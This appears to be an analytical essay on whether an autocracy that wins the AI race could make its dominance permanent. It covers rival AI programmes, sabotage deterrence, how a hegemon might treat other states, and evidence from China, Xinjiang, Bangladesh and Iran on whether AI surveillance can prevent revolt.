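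Stuxnet and the raid on Osirak delayed nuclear programmes, but the governments still wanted them. South Africa dismantled its six bombs because its government no longer wanted them, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003 under pressure and in return for better relations. These cases suggest that to stop rival AI programmes for good, the winner would probably have to control or change the governments that want them.

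### Finding a project that keeps getting smaller

All four methods depend on finding the rival programme, which gets harder as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given result falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ (10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵).

The table shows how much equipment this would take, assuming a training run of 100 days on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (roughly what Nvidia's H100 can do in practice) and use about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

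| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.5 megawatts |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 120 | 170 kilowatts |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1 | 1.4 kilowatts |

A satellite can spot a 40-megawatt data centre, but a 170-kilowatt one could fit in the back of a warehouse and use less electricity than many supermarkets. Better chips would shrink it further. Even if powerful AI took 10²⁸ operations when the winner first built it, a hundred times the table's starting point, a rival would need only about 12,000 chips five years later and 50 after ten years.

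Hiding would probably be harder than this. The threefold improvement comes from a large community of researchers who publish, change jobs and copy one another. If the winner suppressed that community and kept its own discoveries secret, progress elsewhere might slow to, say, 1.5-fold a year. The 10²⁶ result would then still need about 3,800 chips and 5 megawatts after five years. Many of the known improvements also work best at large scale, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, so a small project would not get their full benefit.

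A hidden project would also need compute to run its model. Running millions of copies takes a lot of compute, however little it took to train the model, so a rival could not hide an entire AI workforce in a warehouse. It might hide enough copies to design a weapon or improve its cyberdefences, but it would be reproducing a five-year-old result, and the winner would have more advanced models by then.

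The winner's surveillance would also improve, and AI could check satellite images against electricity records and purchases. But better images of a warehouse reveal little if the building is ordinary. As projects shrank, the winner would have to watch people and individual chips instead of buildings. It might track anyone with the skills to train a model and require every chip to report its location and activity.

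The winner could in principle stop rival AI programmes for good, but it would need access to homes, offices and networks in every country. No independent nuclear power would willingly allow this. The winner could therefore monitor closely enough only in places it already controlled, and the most dangerous rivals would be elsewhere.

### Could rivals stop the winner instead?

Other states could also attack data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They could start covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation after an attack, but MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds.

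If MAIM worked, no autocracy would win the race outright, so the question of permanence would not arise. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, gives three reasons to doubt that it would. AI improves in small steps, so it is hard to say which one should trigger an attack, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. The attack might also fail, because the target could rebuild its data centres or train its models elsewhere. Finally, the threat itself might be too dangerous to make. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might risk American domination rather than threaten an attack.

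In a reply beneath their article, a commenter writing as a co-author of the proposal offers a clearer trigger: thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. The commenter argues that such a project would take months, so rivals could detect and disrupt it. The commenter adds that the incentive to attack depends on the size of the gap between states. Stealing the leader's model might therefore work as well as bombing its data centres, since either would narrow the gap.

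Other critics question whether governments would see the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes, and the Modern War Institute doubts that governments would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that an attacker might have to hit hundreds of targets using unreliable intelligence. He prefers mutual restraint and systems that can withstand an attack.

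Another difficulty, Barnett and Scher write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), is that security at the main AI projects would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let foreign governments see what was happening and interfere. They think visibility is probably high now, while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. The table above suggests how quickly that could happen.

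Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. In their view, states will be tempted to sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends, and MAIM is meant to make that situation more stable. This is a fair reply to people who think the threats can be avoided altogether, but it does not make the threats reliable. A threat that works most of the time would reduce the risk of a permanent winner but not remove it.

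### A reason to strike first

The belief that a victory would be permanent also affects how rivals behave before anyone has won. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it is finished, because attacking afterwards would be pointless. Rivals might choose a limited attack, by cyberweapon or conventional missile, and hope that the leader would not respond with nuclear weapons.

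Keeping spies out would stop rivals from copying the leader's work and keeping up, but those rivals may then conclude that an attack is their only chance. Katzke and Futerman think a leader could avoid serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know how close it was, or believed they might still win. They wrote about an American project, but the argument applies equally to a Chinese one.

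In a report for the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), Jacob Stokes suggested that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to human-level AI first, the United States should consider striking the data centres involved, possibly before the system was finished. Many critics called the idea reckless, according to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026).

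Whether a government would attack a rival's AI programme depends partly on whether the attack would prevent defeat or only delay it. Suppose its leaders consider permanent domination and nuclear war equally bad, and add the two risks together. They think the rival has a 60 per cent chance of dominating them if they do nothing. An attack that cut this to 30 per cent would be worth a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war, because the total risk would fall to 50 per cent. If the rival could rebuild within a year or two, the attack might cut the chance of domination only to 50 per cent. The total risk would then be 70 per cent, and the attack would no longer be worth it. The limits that make it hard for a winner to suppress its rivals also weaken the rivals' case for attacking the winner.

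Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that governments would strike. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over what looks like harmless research. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

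The leading country could try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might persuade other countries that it would not use a decisive advantage against them. It suggests that merely making them more confident of this might be enough to keep them from attacking. An autocracy could make similar promises, but they would be hard to believe if it was demanding that everyone else give up powerful AI. Its rivals would know that once they had complied, they could do little if it broke its promises.

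## What would an autocratic hegemon do to other states?

How much those broken promises would harm other countries depends on what the winner wanted from them. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Chinese AI projects that pulled ahead would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". That describes an ability, and rulers do not use every ability they have. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain how an authoritarian China's lead in AI would lead to Chinese domination. Bauschard mostly means the steps from software to military power, but another missing step is whether China would want to dominate other countries. Even a very repressive state may want little from other countries, as Burma did under General Ne Win.

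### From a ban on threats to annexation

A hegemon could treat another country in at least five ways. The table lists them from mildest to harshest.

| What the hegemon does | Example | How the country might recover |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone but forbids threats | Allied limits on German arms after 1919 | The hegemon stops enforcing the ban |
| Demands deference in foreign policy | The Soviet Union and Finland after 1944 | The hegemon weakens or loses interest |
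| Exports surveillance and censorship | Chinese-built camera systems in Ecuador | Voters or courts restrict their use |
| Installs a friendly regime | The Soviet Union in Eastern Europe | The hegemon stops protecting the regime |
| Annexes it and rules directly | The Soviet Union in the Baltic states | The hegemon itself breaks up |

Even a hegemon that only forbade other states from threatening it would have to ban them from having powerful AI and enforce the ban with intrusive inspections. A country under this ban could never again defend itself against the hegemon, but it might still have free elections and a free press. Its citizens could then still correct their own government's mistakes, an ability that advocates of racing say a defeated democracy would lose.

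To end free elections in another country, the hegemon would have to install a regime or annex the country, unless exported surveillance helped the local government end them by itself. Even then, the loss would last only as long as the hegemon survived and still cared about the result. Annexation is the hardest to undo, because an empire can change who lives in a place. Ethnic Latvians made up about three-quarters of Latvia's population in 1935 and only 52 per cent in 1989, after Soviet deportations and decades of immigration from the rest of the union. Latvia regained its independence in 1991, but after another two or three generations of Soviet rule it might not have had a majority in favour of independence.

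### Reasons to rule and reasons not to

Almost any hegemon would have a security motive for conquering other states, since a nervous ruler could decide that governing a country with good scientists was safer than inspecting it. Conquest may also be profitable. Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal from a modern industrial economy, as Nazi Germany did in western Europe.

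A free society can also worry an autocrat by its example, even if it doesn't threaten him. Beckley and Brands (2022), in *China's Threat to Global Democracy*, point out that autocracies often fall in waves, as they did in Eastern Europe in 1989, so a revolt in one country alarms rulers elsewhere. Taiwan especially worries the Chinese Communist Party because it is prosperous, democratic and Chinese. An autocracy that won the AI race would still have this fear, since even a disarmed democracy would be an example to its people. The fear would be stronger if Caplan is right that contact with free societies made Soviet officials lose faith in their own system.

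Despite these motives, the hegemon might leave other states alone because controlling them would be too expensive, because it doesn't care about them, or because it already has what it wants. A regime that mainly wants to stay in power at home may not care who governs a country such as Peru.

The political scientist John Owen collected 198 cases from the last five centuries in which a state used force to promote particular domestic institutions in another. In *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (2002), he found that several types of state did this, that they usually promoted their own institutions, and that the cases clustered in periods of both high ideological conflict and high international insecurity. Owen argues that the motive is strategic, because a great power that puts its ideological allies in charge of a smaller state can expect them to side with it against its rivals.

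A hegemon without rivals would need such allies less, so Owen's account gives some reason to expect restraint. But the United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq when it had no equal, which suggests that great powers can feel insecure even without a great rival.

### The Soviet Union and its neighbours

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union put communist parties in power across most of Eastern Europe and used its army to keep them there. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956, in which about 2,500 Hungarians died. In 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to end reforms by that country's communist government.

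Finland had fought on Germany's side and lost about a tenth of its territory, but it kept its elections, courts and private businesses. In return it stayed out of Western alliances and took care not to offend Moscow. In 1958 the Soviet Union withdrew its ambassador and held up trade because it disliked a new Finnish coalition, which resigned within months. In 1961 a Soviet note demanding military consultations led the main challenger for the presidency to withdraw. Finnish publishers and broadcasters censored themselves on Soviet subjects. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Finland already had working democratic institutions. It joined the European Union in 1995 and NATO in 2023.

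Moscow had not always been content with deference. When it attacked Finland in November 1939, it announced a puppet government led by a Finnish communist, and it abandoned that government only after a winter in which more than 100,000 Soviet soldiers died. Historians also point out that Finland lay off the main invasion route to Germany, and that occupying it might have pushed Sweden towards the West. If Finland escaped occupation because it was unimportant, an AI-equipped hegemon might leave similar countries alone too, but if the prospect of more casualties deterred Moscow, it would not deter a hegemon with an army of machines.

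### How long do imposed regimes last?

The communist governments of Eastern Europe lasted about forty years, then lost their monopoly on power within months in 1989, once Mikhail Gorbachev made it clear that Soviet troops would not save them. The Afghan government that the United States helped create collapsed in August 2021, before the last American troops left. West Germany and Japan kept the democratic institutions that their occupiers promoted, but both had some earlier experience of elections, and their citizens came to want those institutions.

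Alexander Downes studied about 120 leaders whom foreign states removed over two centuries. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), he reports that these interventions made civil war more likely, and that leaders installed by foreigners were more likely than others to lose power violently. One reason is that a new leader's own people turn against him if he does what his patron wants, but his patron may remove him if he sides with them. Another is that soldiers from the old army often scatter with their weapons and become insurgents.

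Powerful AI might solve both problems for the patron. A puppet ruler whose police were machines would have less reason to fear his own people, and if the patron controlled the machines, the ruler would have far more reason to obey. Downes's cases include many interveners who soon withdrew, so they are better evidence that a half-hearted hegemon would fail than that a determined one would.

### What would AI do to the cost of ruling foreigners?

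Ruling a hostile population has usually taken a lot of people. James Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, observed in 1995 that successful campaigns to pacify one had often needed about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. By this rough rule of thumb, China would need about 140 million people, roughly 70 times as many as now serve in its armed forces, to control the nearly 7 billion people who live outside it. If machines did 95 per cent of the work, it would still need 7 million.

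Empires have avoided such numbers by getting local people to do the work. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British officials governed some 300 million Indians, with Indian clerks, police and soldiers under them. This was cheap, but the government could not function if enough Indians stopped cooperating, and they later used that power. AI could replace many of these intermediaries. It can already translate, read documents and sort through video in languages the occupier's officials do not know.

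Beckley and Brands, like Amodei, expect AI to make repression cheaper, but they are mainly describing what a government does to its own citizens. Xinjiang is the nearest existing test of ruling a resentful and culturally distinct population in this way, and the authorities there have so far used a great deal of labour alongside surveillance. They advertised tens of thousands of police jobs and sent more than a million officials and state employees to stay with local families. This example may have little bearing on a future in which robots could do such work, but it shows that cameras and databases alone have not made this kind of rule cheap.

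If AI let machines do nearly all the work, the hegemon would gain little from taxing conquered workers, though it might still want their land, minerals and energy. A regime indifferent to the people could then leave them alone or displace them.

Reducing an attacker's expected losses matters most when its motive is weak. A government that finds a small democracy mildly irritating will not sacrifice 100,000 lives to replace that country's leaders, but it might be willing to lose a few thousand drones.

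### Did surveillance exports change the countries that bought them?

China already supplies other governments with tools of control. Jennifer Lind, interviewed for Dartmouth's *Smart Authoritarianism* (2025), calls China the world's leading provider of technologies of repression. According to Beckley and Brands, Chinese companies were selling and operating surveillance systems in more than eighty countries by 2020.

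Most of these governments seem to have wanted the systems. In *Four Battlegrounds*, excerpted in Democracy Digest's *How AI Became the Autocrats' New Toolkit*, Paul Scharre writes that China is not forcing its model on an unwilling world. Beckley and Brands accept that many countries want the technology, but add that China can pressure the others by making loans or access to its market conditional on buying it.

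The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss (2019) told a congressional committee that the effects of surveillance systems supplied by China depend heavily on local politics. Ecuador installed cameras with Chinese help, but residents complained that too few staff were available to watch the footage or respond to crimes. The government that took office in 2017 began to investigate how its predecessor had abused the system. Weiss thinks strong privacy laws and courts can limit such abuse, but she agrees that Chinese investment has made it cheaper for authoritarian governments to monitor people.

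The best statistical evidence comes from the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). They found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest, but found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The quality of the importing countries' institutions also declined around the time of the purchases. The technology may have made these governments more repressive, but a government that feels threatened by protests may buy cameras and weaken the courts for the same reason, so it is still uncertain how much the exports themselves changed.

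AI models could spread Chinese rules more quietly than cameras do. Drexel (2026) notes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and cheap Chinese models are finding users abroad. Drexel thinks this is a more likely route for Chinese influence than outright dominance. But his own example of the internet weakens the point, because American engineers designed it to resist central control and China still turned it into an instrument of censorship. A democracy with competent engineers could presumably alter a Chinese open-weight model to suit its own values, if the hegemon allowed it.

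### What does China want?

Rush Doshi's *The long game* (2021) makes the best-known case that China has global ambitions. Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, used memoirs, speeches and internal documents of the Chinese Communist Party to argue that China has followed three successive strategies. From 1989 it tried to blunt American power over China, and from 2008 it built up its own influence in Asia. Since about 2016 it has done both worldwide, with the aim of displacing the United States as the leading state.

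Doshi thinks a fully realised Chinese order in Asia might end American alliances, remove American forces from Japan and Korea, unify Taiwan with China, and lead China's neighbours to defer to it. He also expects "partial hegemony" over much of the developing world, which might gradually extend to industrialised countries. Little of this involves ruling foreigners directly, apart from Taiwan and some disputed islands and waters. It would be a severe defeat for the United States, but it looks more like how the Soviet Union treated Finland than how it treated Hungary. A review in Lawfare argues that Doshi goes too far in implying that China wants to be the only superpower, because the statements he cites do not establish this.

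In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that China is a status quo power whose leaders worry mostly about staying in office. They analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, tracing phrases such as "struggle" and "no intention to replace the United States". They conclude that China's claims concern borders, trade and places such as Taiwan and Tibet. Most of these claims go back at least to the nineteenth century. The claims did not grow as China's economy expanded from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023.

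An obvious objection to relying on official statements is that governments do not announce plans for hegemony. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, writes that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues reply that the government teaches the same message to schoolchildren, so it must at least want its own people to believe it. The newsletter Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* adds that a government that has told its citizens for years that China seeks no hegemony will suffer politically if it contradicts itself. But one of its readers observes that past empires also described their expansion as protecting trade or resisting somebody else's imperialism (Imperial Japan called its conquests a "co-prosperity sphere"), so official language would probably sound much the same whether or not China had larger ambitions.

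Beijing's statements sound modest. In its white paper on national security, the Chinese government (2025) rejects "coercion and pressure in the name of security". When Xi says that the East is rising and the West declining, he often adds that China does not intend to change or replace the United States, according to *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026). In 1974 Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations that if China ever became a superpower that bullied others, the people of the world should help the Chinese people to overthrow it (quoted in Mattis, *A Thorough Explanation of China's Long-Term Strategy*, 2021).

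China's conduct is less modest. When Australia asked for an international inquiry into the origins of covid-19, China put steep tariffs on most of Australia's major exports. China was demanding deference from a country that had threatened nobody. At a Brookings discussion of Doshi's book, the analyst Jude Blanchette noted that what Xi tells foreigners sometimes contradicts what he tells the party.

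Weiss is between these camps. She thinks Beijing has made the world safer for autocracy by protecting other dictators at the United Nations and showing that a country can grow rich without democracy. But it has not tried to export revolution since Mao, and its strategy does not depend on defeating democracy elsewhere. *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* (Scobell and He, 2026) similarly describes a leadership that fears its own people most and believes that the United States wants to break up China and end party rule.

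If they are right, much depends on whether China's leaders fear American power or the existence of free societies. A decisive victory would remove American power, which might satisfy a regime that feared only that. But Beckley and Brands think Xi sees rolling back democracy abroad as part of securing his rule at home. If so, victory would leave him with the same motive and much more power to act on it. Nobody outside the leadership can be sure which view is closer to the truth, and the leaders may disagree among themselves.

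Even on the most benign reading of its intentions, a victorious China would probably stop other states from threatening it. A government that believes the United States wants to destroy it would have a strong reason to prevent the United States from rebuilding its AI programme. To that extent, the condition that the winner chooses to subordinate others is easy to meet.

### When nobody can object

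All this evidence comes from a China that other countries can resist. Weiss attributes China's limited support for Russia's war in Ukraine partly to its fear of secondary sanctions, which the United States could impose on Chinese companies that help Russia. A hegemon would not have to fear such sanctions. Kang and colleagues find that China's aims have long stayed the same, which is a good reason to doubt that they simply grow with its wealth, but the United States was still stronger throughout that period. *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) includes the objection that even if China's goals have stayed the same, it has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown.

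The leaders who first gained such power might sincerely intend to leave other countries alone, but they could not bind their successors. If each new ruler had an independent 10 per cent chance of deciding to install friendly governments abroad, the chance that at least one of ten rulers would do so would be about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A later ruler might withdraw, as Gorbachev did, but the governments installed earlier would by then have had time to destroy the parties, courts and newspapers that could have replaced them.

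## Could AI surveillance prevent popular revolt?

People living under such governments might still revolt, and so might the winner's own citizens. For the winner's rule to last, every such revolt would have to fail. There is more evidence on this condition than on most of the others, because several autocracies have spent two decades building digital surveillance, but all of that evidence comes from tools far weaker than powerful AI.

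### Why revolts surprise everyone

In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found Iran to be an island of stability. As late as the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would manage to quell the unrest. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution, which came within weeks.

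Timur Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) explains such surprises by preference falsification, in which people who dislike their government pretend to support it for as long as the opposition looks weak. In his model, each person knows that he cannot change the outcome alone, so he weighs only what he personally gains and loses. Siding with the government or the opposition brings rewards that grow with that side's support, but a person who pretends to hold views he does not hold loses some of his integrity. Each person therefore joins the opposition openly once its support reaches a certain threshold, which is lower the more he hates the regime.

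Suppose a town has 100 people. The first will protest alone, the second will protest if one other person does, the third if two others do, and so on up to the last, who will protest only if the other 99 do. Once the first person protests, the other 99 follow. Now suppose a visit from the police makes the fourth person wait for four others instead of three. Only three people protest, and the other 97 stay at home, although they dislike the government as much as before. If a rise in the price of bread then makes the fifth person willing to join three others instead of four, all 100 will protest.

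The example shows why surveillance can be so effective, since frightening one person was enough to stop a revolt that everyone wanted. It also shows why a quiet country may not be stable, because nobody in the town could have told from the three protesters how close the government had come to falling.

### Where surveillance breaks the chain

Preference falsification also causes trouble for rulers, because they cannot tell their determined opponents from everyone else. The political scientist Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) that a ruler without this information has to buy off the whole population with welfare and public services, hoping that moderate critics will not join the radicals. A ruler who can identify the radicals can arrest them instead, which is cheaper.

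The timing of repression also matters. Xu cites research on Guatemala, where police could destroy opposition groups by repeatedly breaking up secret organising, but repressing open protests provoked more dissent. China's Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that began in 1998, lets officers act early. If a blacklisted petitioner books a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send someone to stop the trip.

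A government can also keep people from learning how many others share their views. Feldstein's *How Dictators' Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices* describes how governments prevent mass demonstrations by combining targeted surveillance, internet blocking and disinformation. In the town of 100, the second person will stay home if he never hears that the first has gone out.

Surveillance may deter people whom the police never visit. Xu found that both digital surveillance and human informers deterred people from taking part in politics, according to a summary in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). He expects digital surveillance to spread quickly and without much resistance because it is less intrusive. The deterrent may weaken, however. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring makes Chinese citizens more compliant in everyday matters,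 but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk.

### What AI adds to the secret police

East Germany's Stasi did much of this without computers, but it needed a very large staff. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the Stasi Records Archive. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so about one person in 57 worked for the Stasi in some way. At the same ratio, China would need nearly 25 million people.

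The Stasi left 111 kilometres of documents, including informers' reports and summaries of tapped telephone calls. Collecting so much was easier than using it, because somebody had to read each page and connect it with the others. Language models remove most of that work. If each of East Germany's 16 million people had produced 10,000 words a day in letters, calls and conversations, the Stasi would have needed 1.3 million full-time readers, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. At an illustrative price of 10 US cents per million tokens (fragments averaging about three-quarters of a word), a small language model could read the same 160 billion words for about $21,000 a day. For China's 1.4 billion people, the bill would be just under $2 million a day, before the cost of collecting and transcribing the material.

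Using AI to read everything would produce many false alarms. Suppose one Chinese citizen in 10,000 is a potential organiser of revolt, and the software flags 99 per cent of these people and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag nearly 139,000 potential organisers, along with 14 million people who were no threat. Further checks by AI could shorten the list at little expense, but the police would still have to decide how many innocent people they would risk arresting. Mass arrests can cause the backlash that targeted repression avoids.

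In 1989 the Stasi had informers in the opposition groups and reported widespread discontent to the party leadership, so its failure had little to do with missing information. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the authorities did not give the order to shoot, and within weeks much larger crowds were marching elsewhere. Better surveillance might have stopped the first marches, but it could not have made up for the leadership's unwillingness to use force.

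### What studies of China have measured

The best evidence that AI reduces unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper combines news data on 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies. Local agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

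Police buy surveillance technology where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest. On days when there was unrest somewhere in China, they measured how much local conditions such as rain and thunder affected the chance of unrest elsewhere. Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial-recognition contracts, weather that favoured unrest had a quarter less effect. Where they had more of both facial recognition and cameras, the effect fell by about half.

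Two further results suggest the software mattered. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other civilian bodies had no clear effect on unrest, and neither did police cameras without the software. Police departments that bought facial recognition also hired fewer officers the next year, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs.

But people who join unrest only when the weather is good are not very determined, so the study is weaker evidence about people who would protest in a storm. Only about a quarter of the recorded episodes were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, although the results for protests alone were similar. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of the security contracts in Xinjiang. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

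Xu measured what governments did with better information by comparing about 3,000 Chinese counties before and after parts of the Golden Shield Project reached them. The project's first phase built population databases and put identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. Counties in areas that had finished this phase by 2005 then raised their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6 to 11.6 per cent relative to other counties, depending on the statistical method.

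The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. On average, these counties each detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others. The average county detained only 0.13 a year, so Xu describes this as almost a doubling. The result held when he left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest. Welfare and farm spending grew more slowly in counties with surveillance, as his theory predicts, and the shortfall was about 60 per cent larger than the extra spending on security.

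By 2017 the pilot counties were no longer detaining more people than the rest. Xu suggests that they may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but he cannot tell which from his data. Whether surveillance could work permanently depends on the answer. The regime was safer if most dissidents had been arrested, but if they were only hiding, it might have been closer to the kind of surprise revolt that Kuran describes. Xu's figures also measure how much repression increased, not whether it prevented a revolt.

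### Xinjiang

These methods have been used most intensively in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. From about 2016 the authorities collected DNA samples, iris scans and fingerprints from much of the population. They combined these with records from checkpoints, phones and home visits in a police database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the mobile app that officers used with the database, and reported in 2019 that it directed them to people who used unusually large amounts of electricity, avoided their neighbours or often left home by the back door.

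According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them that week to internment camps, which they called "education and training", and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Outside researchers estimate that the camps held a million people or more at their height.

The government continued mass repression in Xinjiang instead of using the software to make a few well-chosen arrests. It accepted huge numbers of false alarms and detained people for ordinary behaviour. There has been no known large uprising in the region since. Xinjiang is therefore strong evidence that a determined state can suppress revolt for years among a population that deeply resents it. It is much weaker evidence about surveillance alone, because the police recruits and visiting officials described earlier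 were also watching people, and the camps removed many of those most likely to resist. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe a system that also combines digital technology with grassroots organisations elsewhere in China.

### Language models as censors and police analysts

There is less evidence about language models, and it is more recent. In March 2025 *TechCrunch* described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a model meant to flag politically sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about corrupt police, reports of rural poverty and an old saying that when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter. A keyword filter would probably miss the saying, but a language model can recognise it as a remark about rulers losing power. Nobody has established who built the system or whether it was used.

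OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts with suspected links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a tool that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of the movements of Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. The request is evidence that someone wanted to build such a tool, but not of how well it would work.

Chatbots may also make it harder for people to learn about discontent. In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused to answer more often than the foreign ones, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. If people come to rely on such models for news, many may never learn of a protest in the next city, even if censors don't delete any posts about it.

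No study has yet measured whether language models reduce protest. Language models may also help protesters, who can use them to write, translate and plan. Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, makes a similar point about the internet and encrypted messages. He thinks the benefits to governments and protesters might stay in balance, though he sees a credible chance that governments will gain the advantage.

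### Three revolts that surveillance did not prevent

By November 2022, China had some of the world's most extensive surveillance and had tracked its citizens' movements for almost three years to control covid-19. On 24 November, a fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people, and many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for delaying the rescue. Over the next few days, people protested in at least 17 cities, some holding up blank sheets of paper, and a few in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down.

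Surveillance failed to prevent China's 2022 protests against Covid restrictions mainly because they needed little organisation. Hundreds of millions of people had lived under the same restrictions and heard about the same deadly fire in Urumqi, so they could guess what others were thinking without a leader to tell them. Surveillance worked much better afterwards, and no lasting movement formed. Police used phone-location data to find people who had been near the protests, searched phones for foreign apps and detained some participants weeks later.

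On 7 December the government abandoned most of its covid restrictions. The protests probably hastened that decision, but the government had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, the virus was spreading beyond control and the lockdowns were damaging the economy. The protesters may have won a change of policy, but this fell far short of regime change, and the concession removed the grievance that had united them.

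Bangladesh's government fell in August 2024 even though it had a national centre for monitoring phones and internet traffic, which was not comparable to China's system. Students began protesting in July against a quota that reserved 30 per cent of government jobs for descendants of people who had fought for independence. The government cut off the internet, imposed a curfew and shot protesters. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August. The killings brought far more people onto the streets. According to Reuters, the army's generals decided on 4 August that their troops would not fire on civilians. The next day the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India. Once the army refused to act against the protesters, being able to identify every one of them would not have helped her.

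Surveillance again failed to prevent a revolt in Iran, but the regime survived by killing people on a scale that Bangladesh's generals had refused to permit. UN investigators reported in March 2025 that Iran was using drones, facial recognition and an app for reporting women who broke the headscarf law. Protests began in late December 2025, when traders in Tehran closed their shops over the collapse of the currency, and spread across the country within days. On 8 January 2026 the government cut off almost all internet access, and its forces killed thousands of people, most of them within about two days. Officials admitted to about 3,100 deaths, while the human rights group HRANA has confirmed around 7,000. The security forces did not split, and the protests subsided.

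### Is revolt becoming harder?

Revolts fail more often than they used to. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or win independence. They reported that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen from 65 per cent in the 1990s to below 34 per cent since 2010, while the rate for violent campaigns had fallen to about 8 per cent.

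Chenoweth gives several reasons for the decline. Campaigns have become smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent since 2010. They rely more on marches and less on strikes, although strikes put more pressure on a government. Social media helps people gather quickly, but it also lets the police see who is coming and does little to build organisations that can survive arrests. Governments have also learned from one another how to suppress protest. Most of the decline happened before facial recognition was widespread, and all of it before the police had capable language models, so AI cannot be the main cause.

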